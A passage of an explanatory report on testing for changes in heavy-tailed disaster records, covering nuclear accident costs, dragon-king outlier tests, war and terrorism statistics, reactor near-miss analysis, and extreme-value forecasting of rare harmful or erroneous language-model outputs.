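*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), a working paper on an earlier version of the data with 174 events, compares a single trend in the accident rate with separate trends before and after Chernobyl. Using separate trends lowered the Akaike information criterion from 165 to 159, which is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio statistic of 10. If the date was fixed in advance, the p-value is about 0.007. If the date was found by searching, the statistic falls short of the critical value of about 11.7 for two parameters.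 An industry response to Chernobyl is a good independent reason to expect a change then, so the p-value of 0.007 is defensible.

The longer decline is much clearer. Reactors had accumulated roughly 2,000 reactor-years before 1980 and added roughly 14,300 from 1980 to 2014. The earlier period had about 12% of the reactor-years but 43% of the events above $20 million. Zhou's frequency test, using reactor-years instead of calendar time, very strongly rejects a constant rate.

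### Did severity change after Three Mile Island?

Wheatley and colleagues also date a change in severity to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Their working paper compares 44 events above $20 million before 1980 with 59 after. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, and a test for any difference between the two distributions gave a p-value of 0.015. They found no further change between the 1980s and the years from 1990 to 2014 (p = 0.98). The final article, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), reports the same fall in the median, by a factor of about 3.5, and a tail exponent of 0.5 to 0.6 for the later period.

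The date of the split was chosen partly because the data appeared to change around 1980. The p-value of 0.015 does not account for that choice, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The split also comes just after one of the largest events, as with Vietnam in the war record.

A more serious difficulty is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used responds mainly to the middle of a distribution. Its result is good evidence that typical costs fell, but weak evidence that the tail became heavier. If costs in both periods had followed a power law from $20 million upwards, the medians would imply a tail exponent of 0.26 before 1980 and 0.51 after, and so a lighter tail in the later period. Wheatley and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the earlier period had fewer very large costs than a power law would predict, while the later period included Chernobyl and Fukushima.

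*Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) lists the fifteen most costly events in the final data, so the largest events can be checked separately. The table combines that list with the working paper's counts above $20 million.

| Cost of at least | Events before 1980 | Events 1980–2014 | Per 1,000 reactor-years before 1980 | Per 1,000 reactor-years 1980–2014 |
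|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 44 | 59 | 22 | 4.1 |
| $1 billion | 8 | 7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| $10 billion | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $100 billion | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Billion-dollar accidents became about eight times rarer per reactor-year. Four of the eight early ones happened at Sellafield in Britain, which also reprocessed fuel, so the number of reactors is a poor measure of exposure there. Without that site, the rate still fell by a factor of about four. If the rate had been constant, there would have been only about a 4% chance that at least this many of the remaining accidents happened before 1980.

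Disasters appear to have become more common only in the last row, which contains two events. At the later rate, there was about a three in four chance of no accident above $100 billion in the 2,000 reactor-years before 1980. The absence of such an accident in that period is therefore weak evidence that the tail changed. Wheatley and colleagues go too far when they write that past reforms "apparently spawned" the extreme accidents. They also claim that the largest accidents are dragon-kings because they are too big for the power law fitted to the others. That claim does not depend on a change in 1979.

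### Opposite headlines from the same accidents

According to the 2016 article, accidents are "decreasing in frequency, but increasing in severity", and nuclear power is, in one sense, "getting safer". These statements are compatible, but either could mislead readers if quoted without the other.

Whether the frequency has changed depends first on the denominator. Accidents above $20 million became about five times rarer per reactor after 1980. But there were between one and two per calendar year both before and after 1980, because the number of reactors grew so much. The rate per reactor is more useful for judging how safely the industry runs a reactor, and the rate per year for judging how often the world should expect such an accident.

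The change in cost is even more sensitive to the choice of measure. The billion-dollar accidents cost about $12 million per reactor-year before 1980 and about $31 million from 1980 on. Without Chernobyl and Fukushima, the later figure is only $1.5 million, so average cost either more than doubled or fell by almost nine-tenths, depending on whether those two accidents are counted. An estimate of total harm has to include them, but leaving them out shows how little evidence there is for a trend in the average.

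Revised costs can also change the totals greatly. Earlier in 2016, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette put the cost of Chernobyl at about $32 billion in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, but the figure in the final data is $259 billion. This revision leaves the number of accidents unchanged and lowers the exponent estimated from the 59 later events only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.54.

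Even a trend in frequency depends on how researchers measure severity, because the measure determines which events count as extreme. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) applies the test for a constant frequency to both financial losses and deaths. Extreme losses became less frequent over time, while the frequency of extreme death tolls stayed fairly stable until about 2005.

### Changes in reporting

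Better record-keeping can look like a change in frequency or severity. If reporters begin to record a larger share of events of every size, the frequency appears to rise and the estimated exponent stays the same. If they mainly add small events, the estimated exponent rises too, as in the example of the overlooked early wars.

Wheatley and colleagues think that Three Mile Island led to both better safety and fuller reporting of small events. If the true distribution of costs was the same before and after 1980, incomplete reporting alone could produce the earlier median of $283 million only if about 70% of the early accidents costing between $20 million and $283 million were missing from the data. There would then have been about 94 accidents above $20 million before 1980, not 44, and the accident rate per reactor would have fallen elevenfold instead of fivefold. Under-reporting could therefore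 explain the change in severity, but it would also mean that the frequency fell further.

Missing records on that scale are hard to rule out. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical list of accidents, so Wheatley and colleagues relied on sources such as English-language newspapers, company reports and academic articles. French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, but hardly any appear in the agency's database. Most are far too small to matter for the tail. The best protection is a threshold high enough that people are unlikely to have overlooked any event above it, which is partly why the fall in billion-dollar accidents is persuasive.

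On the agency's own severity scale, which runs from 1 to 7, scores drop more sharply than costs after 1980. Wheatley and colleagues take this as a possible sign that later scores are too low. Because the scale stops at 7, it also cannot show how much worse Fukushima was than other major accidents. Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

Recent events can look too small because their full costs are not yet known. Bladt and Henningsen (2026), in *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes*, study this problem in insurance, where the payments made so far on a claim are only a lower limit on its final cost. They show that the apparent trend in large claims equals the true trend multiplied by a trend in how completely insurers have observed the claims. If the true frequency is constant but payments on only half of recent large claims have passed the threshold for counting as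 large, the frequency appears to have halved. Their method corrects for this by using information on which claims are still open, but historical lists of disasters rarely include the equivalent information.

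## Can one enormous event show that the tail has changed?

A single event can in principle be too large for the power law that fits the others, but it has to be extraordinarily large, because chance alone often makes the largest event in a heavy tail many times the size of the next one. Even an event that large gives almost no information about the new tail exponent. Chernobyl and Fukushima cost far more than any other nuclear accident, and Wheatley and colleagues think that disasters on this scale have a different cause from smaller ones.

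### Dragon-kings

*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) uses the term "dragon-king" for an event that is much larger than the power law predicts and has a different mechanism. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which can lie far beyond the power law that fits everyone else's wealth, and "dragon" refers to a different kind of animal.

An event that is rare under the fitted power law needs no special explanation. On this view, a great earthquake starts as a small one and keeps growing by chance, and nothing distinguishes it in advance. A dragon-king involves some extra amplification, which Sornette hopes will produce warning signs.

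Sornette gives an example from the stock market. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in four million years. Markets have lost that much within days many times, because in a crash each fall makes another more likely. Daily returns seem to follow an ordinary power law, and the anomaly appears only when he measures whole runs of losses.

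### A test based on gaps

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, designed a test for whether the r largest of n events fit the same power law as the rest. It has four steps:

1. Put the log-severities in order, from the largest to the smallest.
2. Measure the gap between each one and the next. For the smallest event, measure the gap down to the threshold.
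3. Multiply each gap by its rank, so that the gap below the largest event counts once, the next gap twice, and so on.
4. Divide the average of the first r results by the average of the other n − r.

Under a power law, the gap below the k-th largest event averages 1/(ka), so smaller events lie closer together. Multiplying each gap by its k gives them all the same exponential distribution, with mean 1/a. The ratio in the last step therefore follows an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom. The exponent a cancels, so the test doesn't require an estimate of it.

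A second test, the U-test, compares sizes directly with the fitted law. It estimates the exponent without the suspected outliers, then calculates the probability that the largest of n events would be at least as large as the one observed. It does the same for the second largest and so on. Britain had 194 cities with more than 50,300 people, and their fitted exponent without London was 1.50. Under that law, each city has a 0.053% chance of reaching London's 7.6 million, so the chance that at least one of the 194 does is 9.8%.

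Pisarenko and Sornette count anything below 10% as a dragon-king, which is twice the usual 5% level.

| Places compared | Suspects | Gap test below 10%? | Lowest p-value in the U-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cities | London | Yes, using at least 5 other gaps | 0.098 |
| Russian cities | Moscow and Saint Petersburg | Yes, using at least 3 other gaps | 0.21 |
| French urban areas | Paris | Yes (p = 0.007) | 0.145 |
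| US cities | New York | No | 0.40 |
| German cities, 55 largest | Berlin | No | 0.43 |
| German cities, 15 largest | The four largest | Yes, using at least 7 other gaps | 0.0006 |
| US urban areas, 39 largest | New York | No | 0.27 |
| US urban areas, 14 largest | New York, Los Angeles and Chicago | Yes, using 6 to 8 other gaps | 0.099 |

Their main analysis of city sizes covers 13 countries and finds dragon-kings in two, Britain and Russia. If all 13 followed exact power laws, tests at the 10% level would still produce two or more false positives about 38% of the time. The evidence for London is stronger than this suggests, because later tests with other statistics confirmed the result. The evidence for Moscow and Saint Petersburg is weaker, because the two tests disagree and the sizes of the other Russian cities don't follow a power law closely.

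### How large does an outlier have to be?

The gap below the largest event is exponential with rate a, so there is a simple formula for how far ahead the largest event will be by chance:

P(largest is more than q times the second largest) = q^(−a)

In Sornette and Ouillon's *Dragon-kings* (2012), a review of the field, the seismologists Main and Naylor warn that the largest event from an ordinary power law can be at least ten times as large as the second largest. This happens 3% of the time when the exponent a is 1.5, and 30% of the time when it is 0.53, the exponent for wars.

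For 51 events and one suspected outlier, the F statistic must exceed 3.09 to be significant at the 5% level. The other gaps between successive log severities, multiplied by their ranks, average about 1/a, so the largest event must be about e^(3.09/a) times as large as the second largest.

| Tail exponent a | Ratio needed at the 5% level | Ratio needed at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
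| 1.5 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.53 | 340 | 85 |

A war 340 times as deadly as the Second World War would kill about 5.7 billion people in battle. The required ratio is even higher for the actual war record, because a new largest war would push every other war down one rank. This gives the gaps between them more weight and raises the average from 1.89 to 2.06. The required ratio rises to about 570, or 9.5 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive. At the 10% level, the new war would still have to kill about 2.1 billion people.

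A longer record barely helps. With an unlimited number of earlier events, the ratio needed at the 5% level for a = 0.53 falls only from 340 to 285.

The test also has little power. If some mechanism multiplied the size of the largest event by A, the test at the 5% level would detect this with a probability of about 0.05 × A^a, up to 1. For wars, it would detect a tenfold amplification only 17% of the time, and 80% power would require an amplification of about 190-fold. With a = 1.5, a sixfold amplification would give 80% power.

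The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest terrorist attack, are a closer case. If a is about 1.4, a typical estimate for terrorism, a lead that large has a probability of 8% or 9%, which is significant at Pisarenko and Sornette's level but not at the usual one. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put the chance of at least one attack that deadly since 1968 at 11–35%, so they did not need a special mechanism to explain it. A published *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) accepts this for terrorism as a whole. But the result depends partly on which attacks are included in the comparison. If only those in the same weapon category, "other", are included, the probability is about 6%, with a range from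 0 to 24%.

### When outliers hide one another

The gap test with one suspect can miss two outliers of similar size because the gap between them is small, an error called masking. The Correlates of War data give about 8.6 million battle deaths for the First World War, so the Second was only twice as deadly, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.7. Testing the two World Wars together uses the much larger gap down to the Iran–Iraq war, but the p-value is still about 0.3. The reverse error, swamping, happens when a researcher tests too many suspects together and a true outlier makes ordinary events look like outliers too.

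Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, propose an inward test that examines events one at a time, starting with the largest. The test statistic is the event's log-excess divided by the sum of the log-excesses of all events outside the top m, where m is the largest number of outliers the researcher considers possible. Leaving all m out of the sum prevents hidden outliers from inflating it. If the result is significant, the researcher removes that event and tests the next largest, stopping at the first result that isn't significant.

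The older alternative is an outward test, which starts with the smallest suspect and works up. It needs a stricter critical value at each step, because any step could produce a false positive. A third method fits a mixture of two distributions, one for ordinary events and one for a cluster of outliers. Wheatley and Sornette compared the three methods on simulated records of 50 events, with up to ten suspects and a nominal false positive rate of 10%.

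| Outliers in the simulated record | Inward test | Outward test | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| One | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| Five, spread out | 95% | 97% | 63% |
| Five, in a tight cluster | 4% | 89% | 95% |

No test works well in every case. Wheatley and Sornette advise matching the test to the pattern of suspected outliers, which makes sense when theory predicts the pattern. When researchers choose the test after looking at a plot, the p-value is too low, as it is when they choose a break date from the data.

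### Nuclear accidents, crashes and epidemics

For nuclear accidents, the answer depends heavily on the method. Wheatley and colleagues measured radiation releases on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means ten times as much radiation. Most releases follow a power law up to about 5. Four accidents (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union) lie between 7 and 8, and none fall between the two groups.

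For the 15 largest releases, Wheatley and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 from the mixture method, while Wheatley and Sornette report 0.01, although their fitted values are identical. The inward test gives 0.48, as expected for a tight cluster. With the 20 largest releases, the mixture method's p-value rises to 0.06. The empty stretch between 5 and 7 is striking, but 15 events are too few to rule out chance.

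The evidence from costs is weaker. Wheatley and colleagues applied the gap test to the three costliest accidents since 1980 and got p-values of around 0.1 across a wide range of thresholds. They used the old estimate of $32 billion for Chernobyl. They acknowledge that the sample is too small to describe a separate regime of extreme costs.

For financial crashes, Wheatley and Sornette had much more data. They measured runs of losses within the trading day for 11 American and European stock index futures from 2005 to 2011, and found at least one outlier in eight of them. The tail exponents were between 4.1 and 4.8, so an outlier did not have to be much larger than the other losses. But the number of outliers sometimes depended on how many events they included. For S&P 500 futures, they called the choice between zero and seven outliers "more subjective".

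Wheatley and Sornette also disagree with Schluter and Trede, who found in 2008 that the stock market crash of October 1987 was not an outlier. Schluter and Trede estimated the tail from 732 returns and tested the two largest. Wheatley and Sornette argue that many of the 732 lie outside the power law, and that the second-largest fall masks the largest. Using 200 returns and testing six suspected outliers, they get p = 0.04. Their objections are reasonable, but they chose both numbers after looking at the plot.

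The epidemic study is the least convincing. Wheatley and Sornette took 167 epidemics since 1960 that each killed between 300 and 10,000 people and added an Egyptian cholera outbreak from 1947 that killed 10,276. They report that the gap test gives p = 0.002, but that is impossible. Twenty epidemics since 1960 each killed at least 4,300 people, so the cholera outbreak was at most 2.4 times as deadly as the next largest. With their exponent of 1.05, the p-value must be at least 0.4.

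The 1918 influenza pandemic, with about 50 million deaths, is far outside the fitted law by any test. But the comparison adds a worldwide pandemic from an earlier period to a list of mostly smaller outbreaks. Sornette and Ouillon object to a similar step in a Colorado River study, which added two older floods to a 42-year record. The largest flood in many centuries will naturally look out of place among floods from a few decades.

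The 2009 influenza pandemic does belong to the later period. It killed at least 15 times as many people as the next deadliest event in the data, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 or less. An updated version of the study by Sornette and Wei (2024) again reports significant outliers in all five of its case studies, which also include city sizes.

### Outlier or poor fit?

In *Black swans or dragon kings?*, Janczura and Weron (2011) suggest another test. They fit a power law to the largest 10% of observations, leaving out the top 1%, and draw a 95% confidence interval around the fitted line. Points outside the interval are candidate dragon-kings.

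They applied it to insured losses from American catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The three largest were Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center, and all three lay within the interval. But when they used a Pareto distribution fitted to all the losses, two of the three were outliers. They also found many outliers in Australian electricity prices and few in German ones.

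Janczura and Weron's most revealing example is a set of 1,543 runs of losses on the Nasdaq index. There are no outliers from a curve fitted to the tail, but nearly all of the largest 10% are outliers if the curve is fitted to all the data, as in earlier work by Johansen and Sornette. Janczura and Weron conclude that the curve fitted to all the data is wrong and that dragon-kings are "a model dependent feature". Sornette and Ouillon reply that the largest 10% must follow a different regime with its own mechanism. Janczura and Weron's reading is more plausible, because a single curved distribution could produce the same pattern, and the largest 10% includes around 150 events, which is too many to call exceptional.

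Wheatley and Sornette's own simulations support this concern. They generated samples of 30 events with no outliers from a distribution slightly heavier than a power law. The tests reported outliers in 30–50% of the samples instead of 10%, while a direct test of the power law missed the poor fit about half the time.

The choice of threshold creates the same problem. Pisarenko and Sornette pick both the threshold and the number of suspects "by visual inspection". Restricting the German data to the 15 largest cities raises the fitted exponent from 1.3 to 4.5, and with a tail that steep, the four largest cities all count as dragon-kings. Pisarenko and Sornette accept that something may be a dragon-king only relative to the data chosen for comparison.

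Some of these choices can be automated. *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev, 2018) uses the data to choose how many of the largest events to leave out when estimating the exponent. Wheatley and Sornette recommend repeating a test with different thresholds and accepting an outlier only if several consecutive tests find it. Both are improvements, but they still assume that the remaining events follow a power law.

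### What a single outlier can establish

A significant result is evidence that a single power law doesn't fit all the events. It doesn't identify the mechanism, because an outside shock and internal amplification can produce the same kind of result. Many of the largest outliers in European stock futures came on the day of the London bombings in July 2005, while those in American futures came during the "flash crash" of May 2010, which Wheatley and Sornette attribute to the market's own instability.

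Experiments can provide much better evidence about mechanisms. Sornette and Ouillon describe a study of rats given a drug that causes seizures. At low doses, seizure sizes followed a power law. At the highest tolerable doses, a separate group of very large seizures also appeared. The researchers controlled the suspected cause and could observe many large events, which nobody can do with wars or reactor meltdowns.

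Li and Sornette (2025), in *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, tested whether two large earthquakes in northern China were outliers compared with earlier earthquakes nearby. The p-values were 0.003–0.01 for Haicheng in 1975 and 0.02–0.05 for Tangshan in 1976, though they warn that they had few earlier earthquakes for comparison. Foreshocks helped officials forecast the Haicheng earthquake and evacuate the area. Officials gave no warning before the Tangshan earthquake, which killed nearly 240,000 people. In hindsight, Li and Sornette think a more systematic procedure might have predicted it.

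An outlier can also occur without any change over time. In December 1999, a storm brought 410 millimetres of rain in a day to Maiquetía airport in Venezuela, where the highest daily total since 1961 had been 140. Süveges and Davison, as summarised by Sornette and Ouillon, explain the airport's rainfall with three types of wet spell, one of which has a much heavier tail. All three types could have been present throughout, with the heavy-tailed type rarely producing an extreme.

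A single event is even less useful for estimating a new exponent. With one exceedance, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for a is about 146 times the lower end. Choosing the event because it was enormous also biases the estimate towards a heavier tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.4 from the five costliest nuclear accidents, with a standard error of 0.19, which is compatible with the 0.55 they found for all the accidents since 1980.

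Adding the event to the existing record doesn't solve the problem, because the Hill estimator gives it the same weight as any other exceedance. If a war killed all eight billion people alive, the estimated exponent for interstate wars would fall only from 0.525 to 0.47, a change of less than one standard error.

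## Can small incidents and near misses replace missing catastrophes?

Small events are much more common than catastrophes, so a test that includes them can reach a useful sample size much sooner. But this works only if small and large events share one tail exponent and respond to the same changes, and in several well-studied records they do not. Near misses can still help when engineers understand how a minor failure could grow into a major one. Even then, near misses are a better guide to the frequency of disasters than to their size.

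### What a lower threshold gains

Under a power law, lowering the threshold tenfold multiplies the number of events above it by 10^a, which is 3.4 when a = 0.53 and 10 when a = 1. Detecting a doubled exponent requires 33 events on each side of the change. Interstate wars above Clauset's threshold start about once every 3.5 years, so collecting 33 of them takes nearly 120 years. With a threshold ten times lower and a = 0.53, it would take about 35 years.

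The list of interstate wars includes wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, about a seventh of the threshold above which Clauset fitted a power law. If the power law held down to 1,000 deaths, the list would contain about 144 wars, but it has 95. Either many small wars are missing or small wars follow a different distribution, and either would bias an exponent estimated from the whole list.

Lowering the threshold to include 3.4 times as many events would reduce the standard error from 14% of the exponent, with 51 events, to just under 8%. The lower threshold therefore gives a better estimate even if the added events bias the exponent, as long as they shift it by less than about 12%.

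### Richardson's two exponents

Richardson collected data on "deadly quarrels" ranging from murders to world wars. As Fagan and colleagues recount, he found a density exponent of about 2.4 for quarrels with up to about 1,000 deaths and 1.5 for larger ones. The tail exponents are therefore about 1.4 and 0.5.

An estimate of the risk of great wars based on smaller quarrels would have been far too low. With the exponent of 1.4 for smaller quarrels, a quarrel that reaches 1,000 deaths has a 1 in 16,000 chance of reaching a million, compared with 1 in 32 with the exponent of 0.5 for great wars.

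Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, are more optimistic about learning from small events. They argue that when wars follow a single power law, large wars may simply be scaled-up versions of small ones. Richardson's break at 1,000 deaths limits how small a war this argument can cover.

Their evidence on terrorism is stronger. They studied nearly 400 terrorist groups from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups attack more often as they grow and gain experience, but their attacks do not become deadlier. If that is right, a rise in a group's small attacks is good evidence that its large ones will become more frequent too.

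### Estimating the chance of another 11 September

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard used smaller attacks to estimate an 11–35% probability of an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. Their database has 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. They removed the 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749, and fitted several distributions to the tail of the rest. They repeated each fit on 10,000 random resamples of the data to measure the uncertainty.

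| Distribution and data | Chance of at least one such attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, threshold of 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential, threshold of 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, a second database with a broader definition of terrorism | 53% | 12–85% |

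The data could not distinguish between the three distributions, so the choice between them alone changes the answer by a factor of about three.

The estimate also depends on the threshold. A simple calculation with a tail exponent of 1.4 gives a 32% chance with a threshold of ten deaths but only 18% with a threshold of one. The lower threshold gives the wrong answer because it implies that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when the actual share is 7.5%. The gap is wider for attacks in developed countries, where Clauset and Woodard estimated a 3% chance when their algorithm chose the threshold, which gave most of the weight to small attacks, and 23% when they fixed it at ten deaths.

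A threshold that is too low can also make the risk look too high. In another published *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang applied the method to simulated attacks. In two of their six set-ups, intervals meant to contain the true probability 90% of the time contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. In the set-up with the 71% figure, the algorithm tended to choose too low a threshold and too heavy a tail.

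Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. They put the chance of another attack this deadly at 19–46% if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and at 4–12% if there were 400. These forecasts assume that the numbers of small and large attacks rise and fall together. This assumption has some support, because the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8% even as the yearly total rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. But that doesn't show whether the number of attacks that kill thousands also rises with the total.

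A contributor to the same published debate doubts that past events are enough to forecast rare ones. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on history would have expected no American presidents to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were. A list of near misses would have shown some risk, since a man had tried to shoot Andrew Jackson with two pistols in 1835 and both had misfired.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

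A reactor core usually melts only after several failures in a row. For example, a plant might lose its outside power supply, its emergency diesel generators might fail to start, and its operators might not restore power before the batteries run down. A near miss is an event in which only part of such a sequence happens.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied these events since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The law requires plant operators to report safety failures, so the programme began with an unusually complete record. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them closely and found nine precursors, plus a tenth for which the operator had filed no report.

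The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts assign each event a probability. They enter the failures that occurred into a computer model of the plant and calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If equipment was broken but nothing triggered an emergency, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

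In July 2024, one of the South Texas reactors lost outside power, and its emergency generators and pumps started up. The analysts put the conditional probability of core damage at four in a million. The provisional estimate for a relief valve that was out of order for a year at the same reactor was three in a million.

Analysts estimate the frequency of core damage by adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied one case of severe core damage per 435 reactor-years, while the 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 implied one per 6,250. The earlier period includes the meltdown at Three Mile Island, which may account for much of the difference. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another meltdown. The earlier rate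 would have produced about ten, so the lower estimate was closer to the truth.

### What the sum leaves out

Precursor analysis still has the problem of heavy tails, because a few serious events can dominate the total risk. The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk.

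A test with 74 events could detect a doubling or halving of their frequency midway through the decade about 80% of the time. The NRC found no significant rise in any group of precursors and takes this as evidence that the industry's risk management is effective. That conclusion is much too strong for the most serious events, because there were only two and a test with so few would miss almost any change in frequency.

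Lowering the threshold also adds fewer events than a power law would predict. In Sattison's figures for 1984 to 1986, 5 precursors had a conditional probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and 33 had a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 100,000 raised the total only to 63, and lowering it to 1 in a million raised it to 92. The mildest events may be less common than a power law implies, or analysts may have screened many of them out.

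The sum leaves out some events. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. The programme also excludes reports about security, so the total does not cover the risk of sabotage. Nor can analysts calculate the probability of a sequence of failures that the plant's model does not include.

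Trends are also hard to interpret, because the NRC has repeatedly changed its models and its rules for selecting events. For this reason, Sattison warns against inferring overall trends in risk from the programme's reports.

Most importantly for the tail exponent, the calculation stops at core damage. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl would each count as one damaged core, although Chernobyl was far more harmful. Precursors can therefore show whether meltdowns are becoming more likely, but not whether the worst ones are becoming more severe.

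### The accident triangle

Herbert Heinrich claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would reduce deaths in the same proportion. That follows only if the ratios stay fixed, which is much like assuming a constant tail exponent.

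The ratio of minor to fatal accidents does not always stay fixed. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to be more common when accidents overall were less common. In the United States, the rate of recorded non-fatal injuries in private industry fell from 3.6 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers between 2009 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the death rate for all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years.

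Counts of minor injuries can be a poor guide to the risk of deaths, partly because the two often have different causes. Better gloves, for example, prevent cut hands but not deaths from falls. Workers who fear blame may also hide a sprained wrist, whereas an employer can rarely hide a death. A workplace that discourages reporting can therefore look safer while becoming more dangerous.

Defenders of the triangle can reasonably reply that it may still hold for a single hazard. If fewer people fall from scaffolding, fewer should die that way. This is a good argument for counting accidents that could have killed someone, as the nuclear programme tries to do, instead of all minor injuries.

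### Rare behaviour in language models

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand requests before release, and users then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to estimate what will go wrong at the larger scale.

The near misses here are requests that did not produce a harmful answer but could have. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so each request has a probability p of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate p for each test request, convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. They plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each score. Extreme value theory suggests that the far end of this plot should be close to a straight line, so they extend that line to larger numbers of requests.

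Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests works once in a million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries. The line then predicts that the most dangerous of 10,000 requests works about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, mostly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of models and sample sizes, the share was 72%. Their method, which used only the most dangerous test requests, worked better than fitting a lognormal curve to all of them. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal curve.

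These conditions were favourable because the model stayed the same and the test requests came from the same source as the ones being forecast. Real users change their requests when they learn what works, and Jones and colleagues did not test how well the method works when that happens. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, much less than the step from a test to billions of requests. The method forecasts how often a behaviour will occur but does not forecast how much harm it will do.

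*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) studies severity instead. Wang put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models and had other language models score the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (the worst errors). A stretched exponential fitted the errors best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four, an exponential for four, and a pure power law for none.

The harm that errors cause could still follow a power law, even though the scores stop at 4 and so have no long tail. If the scale were logarithmic, an exponential distribution of scores would correspond to a power law for harm. But nobody has measured how much harm a point represents.

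Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. Errors became rarer with increasing severity at about the same rate (the exponent) in both sets, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.

Mild and severe errors also differed in kind. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to retrieve a fact, such as a wrong date, and none as fabrications. Among the most severe errors, 14% were retrieval failures and 39% were fabrications. Fixing the most common errors might therefore do little to reduce the most severe ones.

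The threshold affects whether larger models look better or worse. When Wang chose a separate threshold for each model, larger models of the standard "dense" type tended to have heavier tails. With a single threshold of 1.5, they tended to have lighter tails. He takes this to mean that larger models make fewer small slips but a higher share of their serious errors are very severe. Using separate thresholds makes the comparison less reliable, because the thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 3 and the tails are curved.

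### When small events are informative

Small events are most useful when they share a mechanism with large ones. Researchers can test this by estimating the exponent separately in the lower and upper parts of the range. Very different exponents, like Richardson's, are a reason to keep the parts separate. Similar exponents are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because two mechanisms can happen to produce the same exponent. A known sequence of causes, as in the reactor models, is better evidence.

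The severity scale should also be continuous and uncapped. When Wang merged his nine severity levels into five, the new ranking of models by their tails had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

Small incidents can stand in for missing catastrophes only if reporting stays the same for events of every size. Before 1998, Clauset and Woodard's database covered mainly international attacks, which had a tail exponent of 0.92. It then added domestic attacks, and the exponent for the full record is about 1.4. Someone comparing the two periods could mistake this change in coverage for a change in terrorism. People using AI incident databases could make the same mistake if the databases rely on press coverage.

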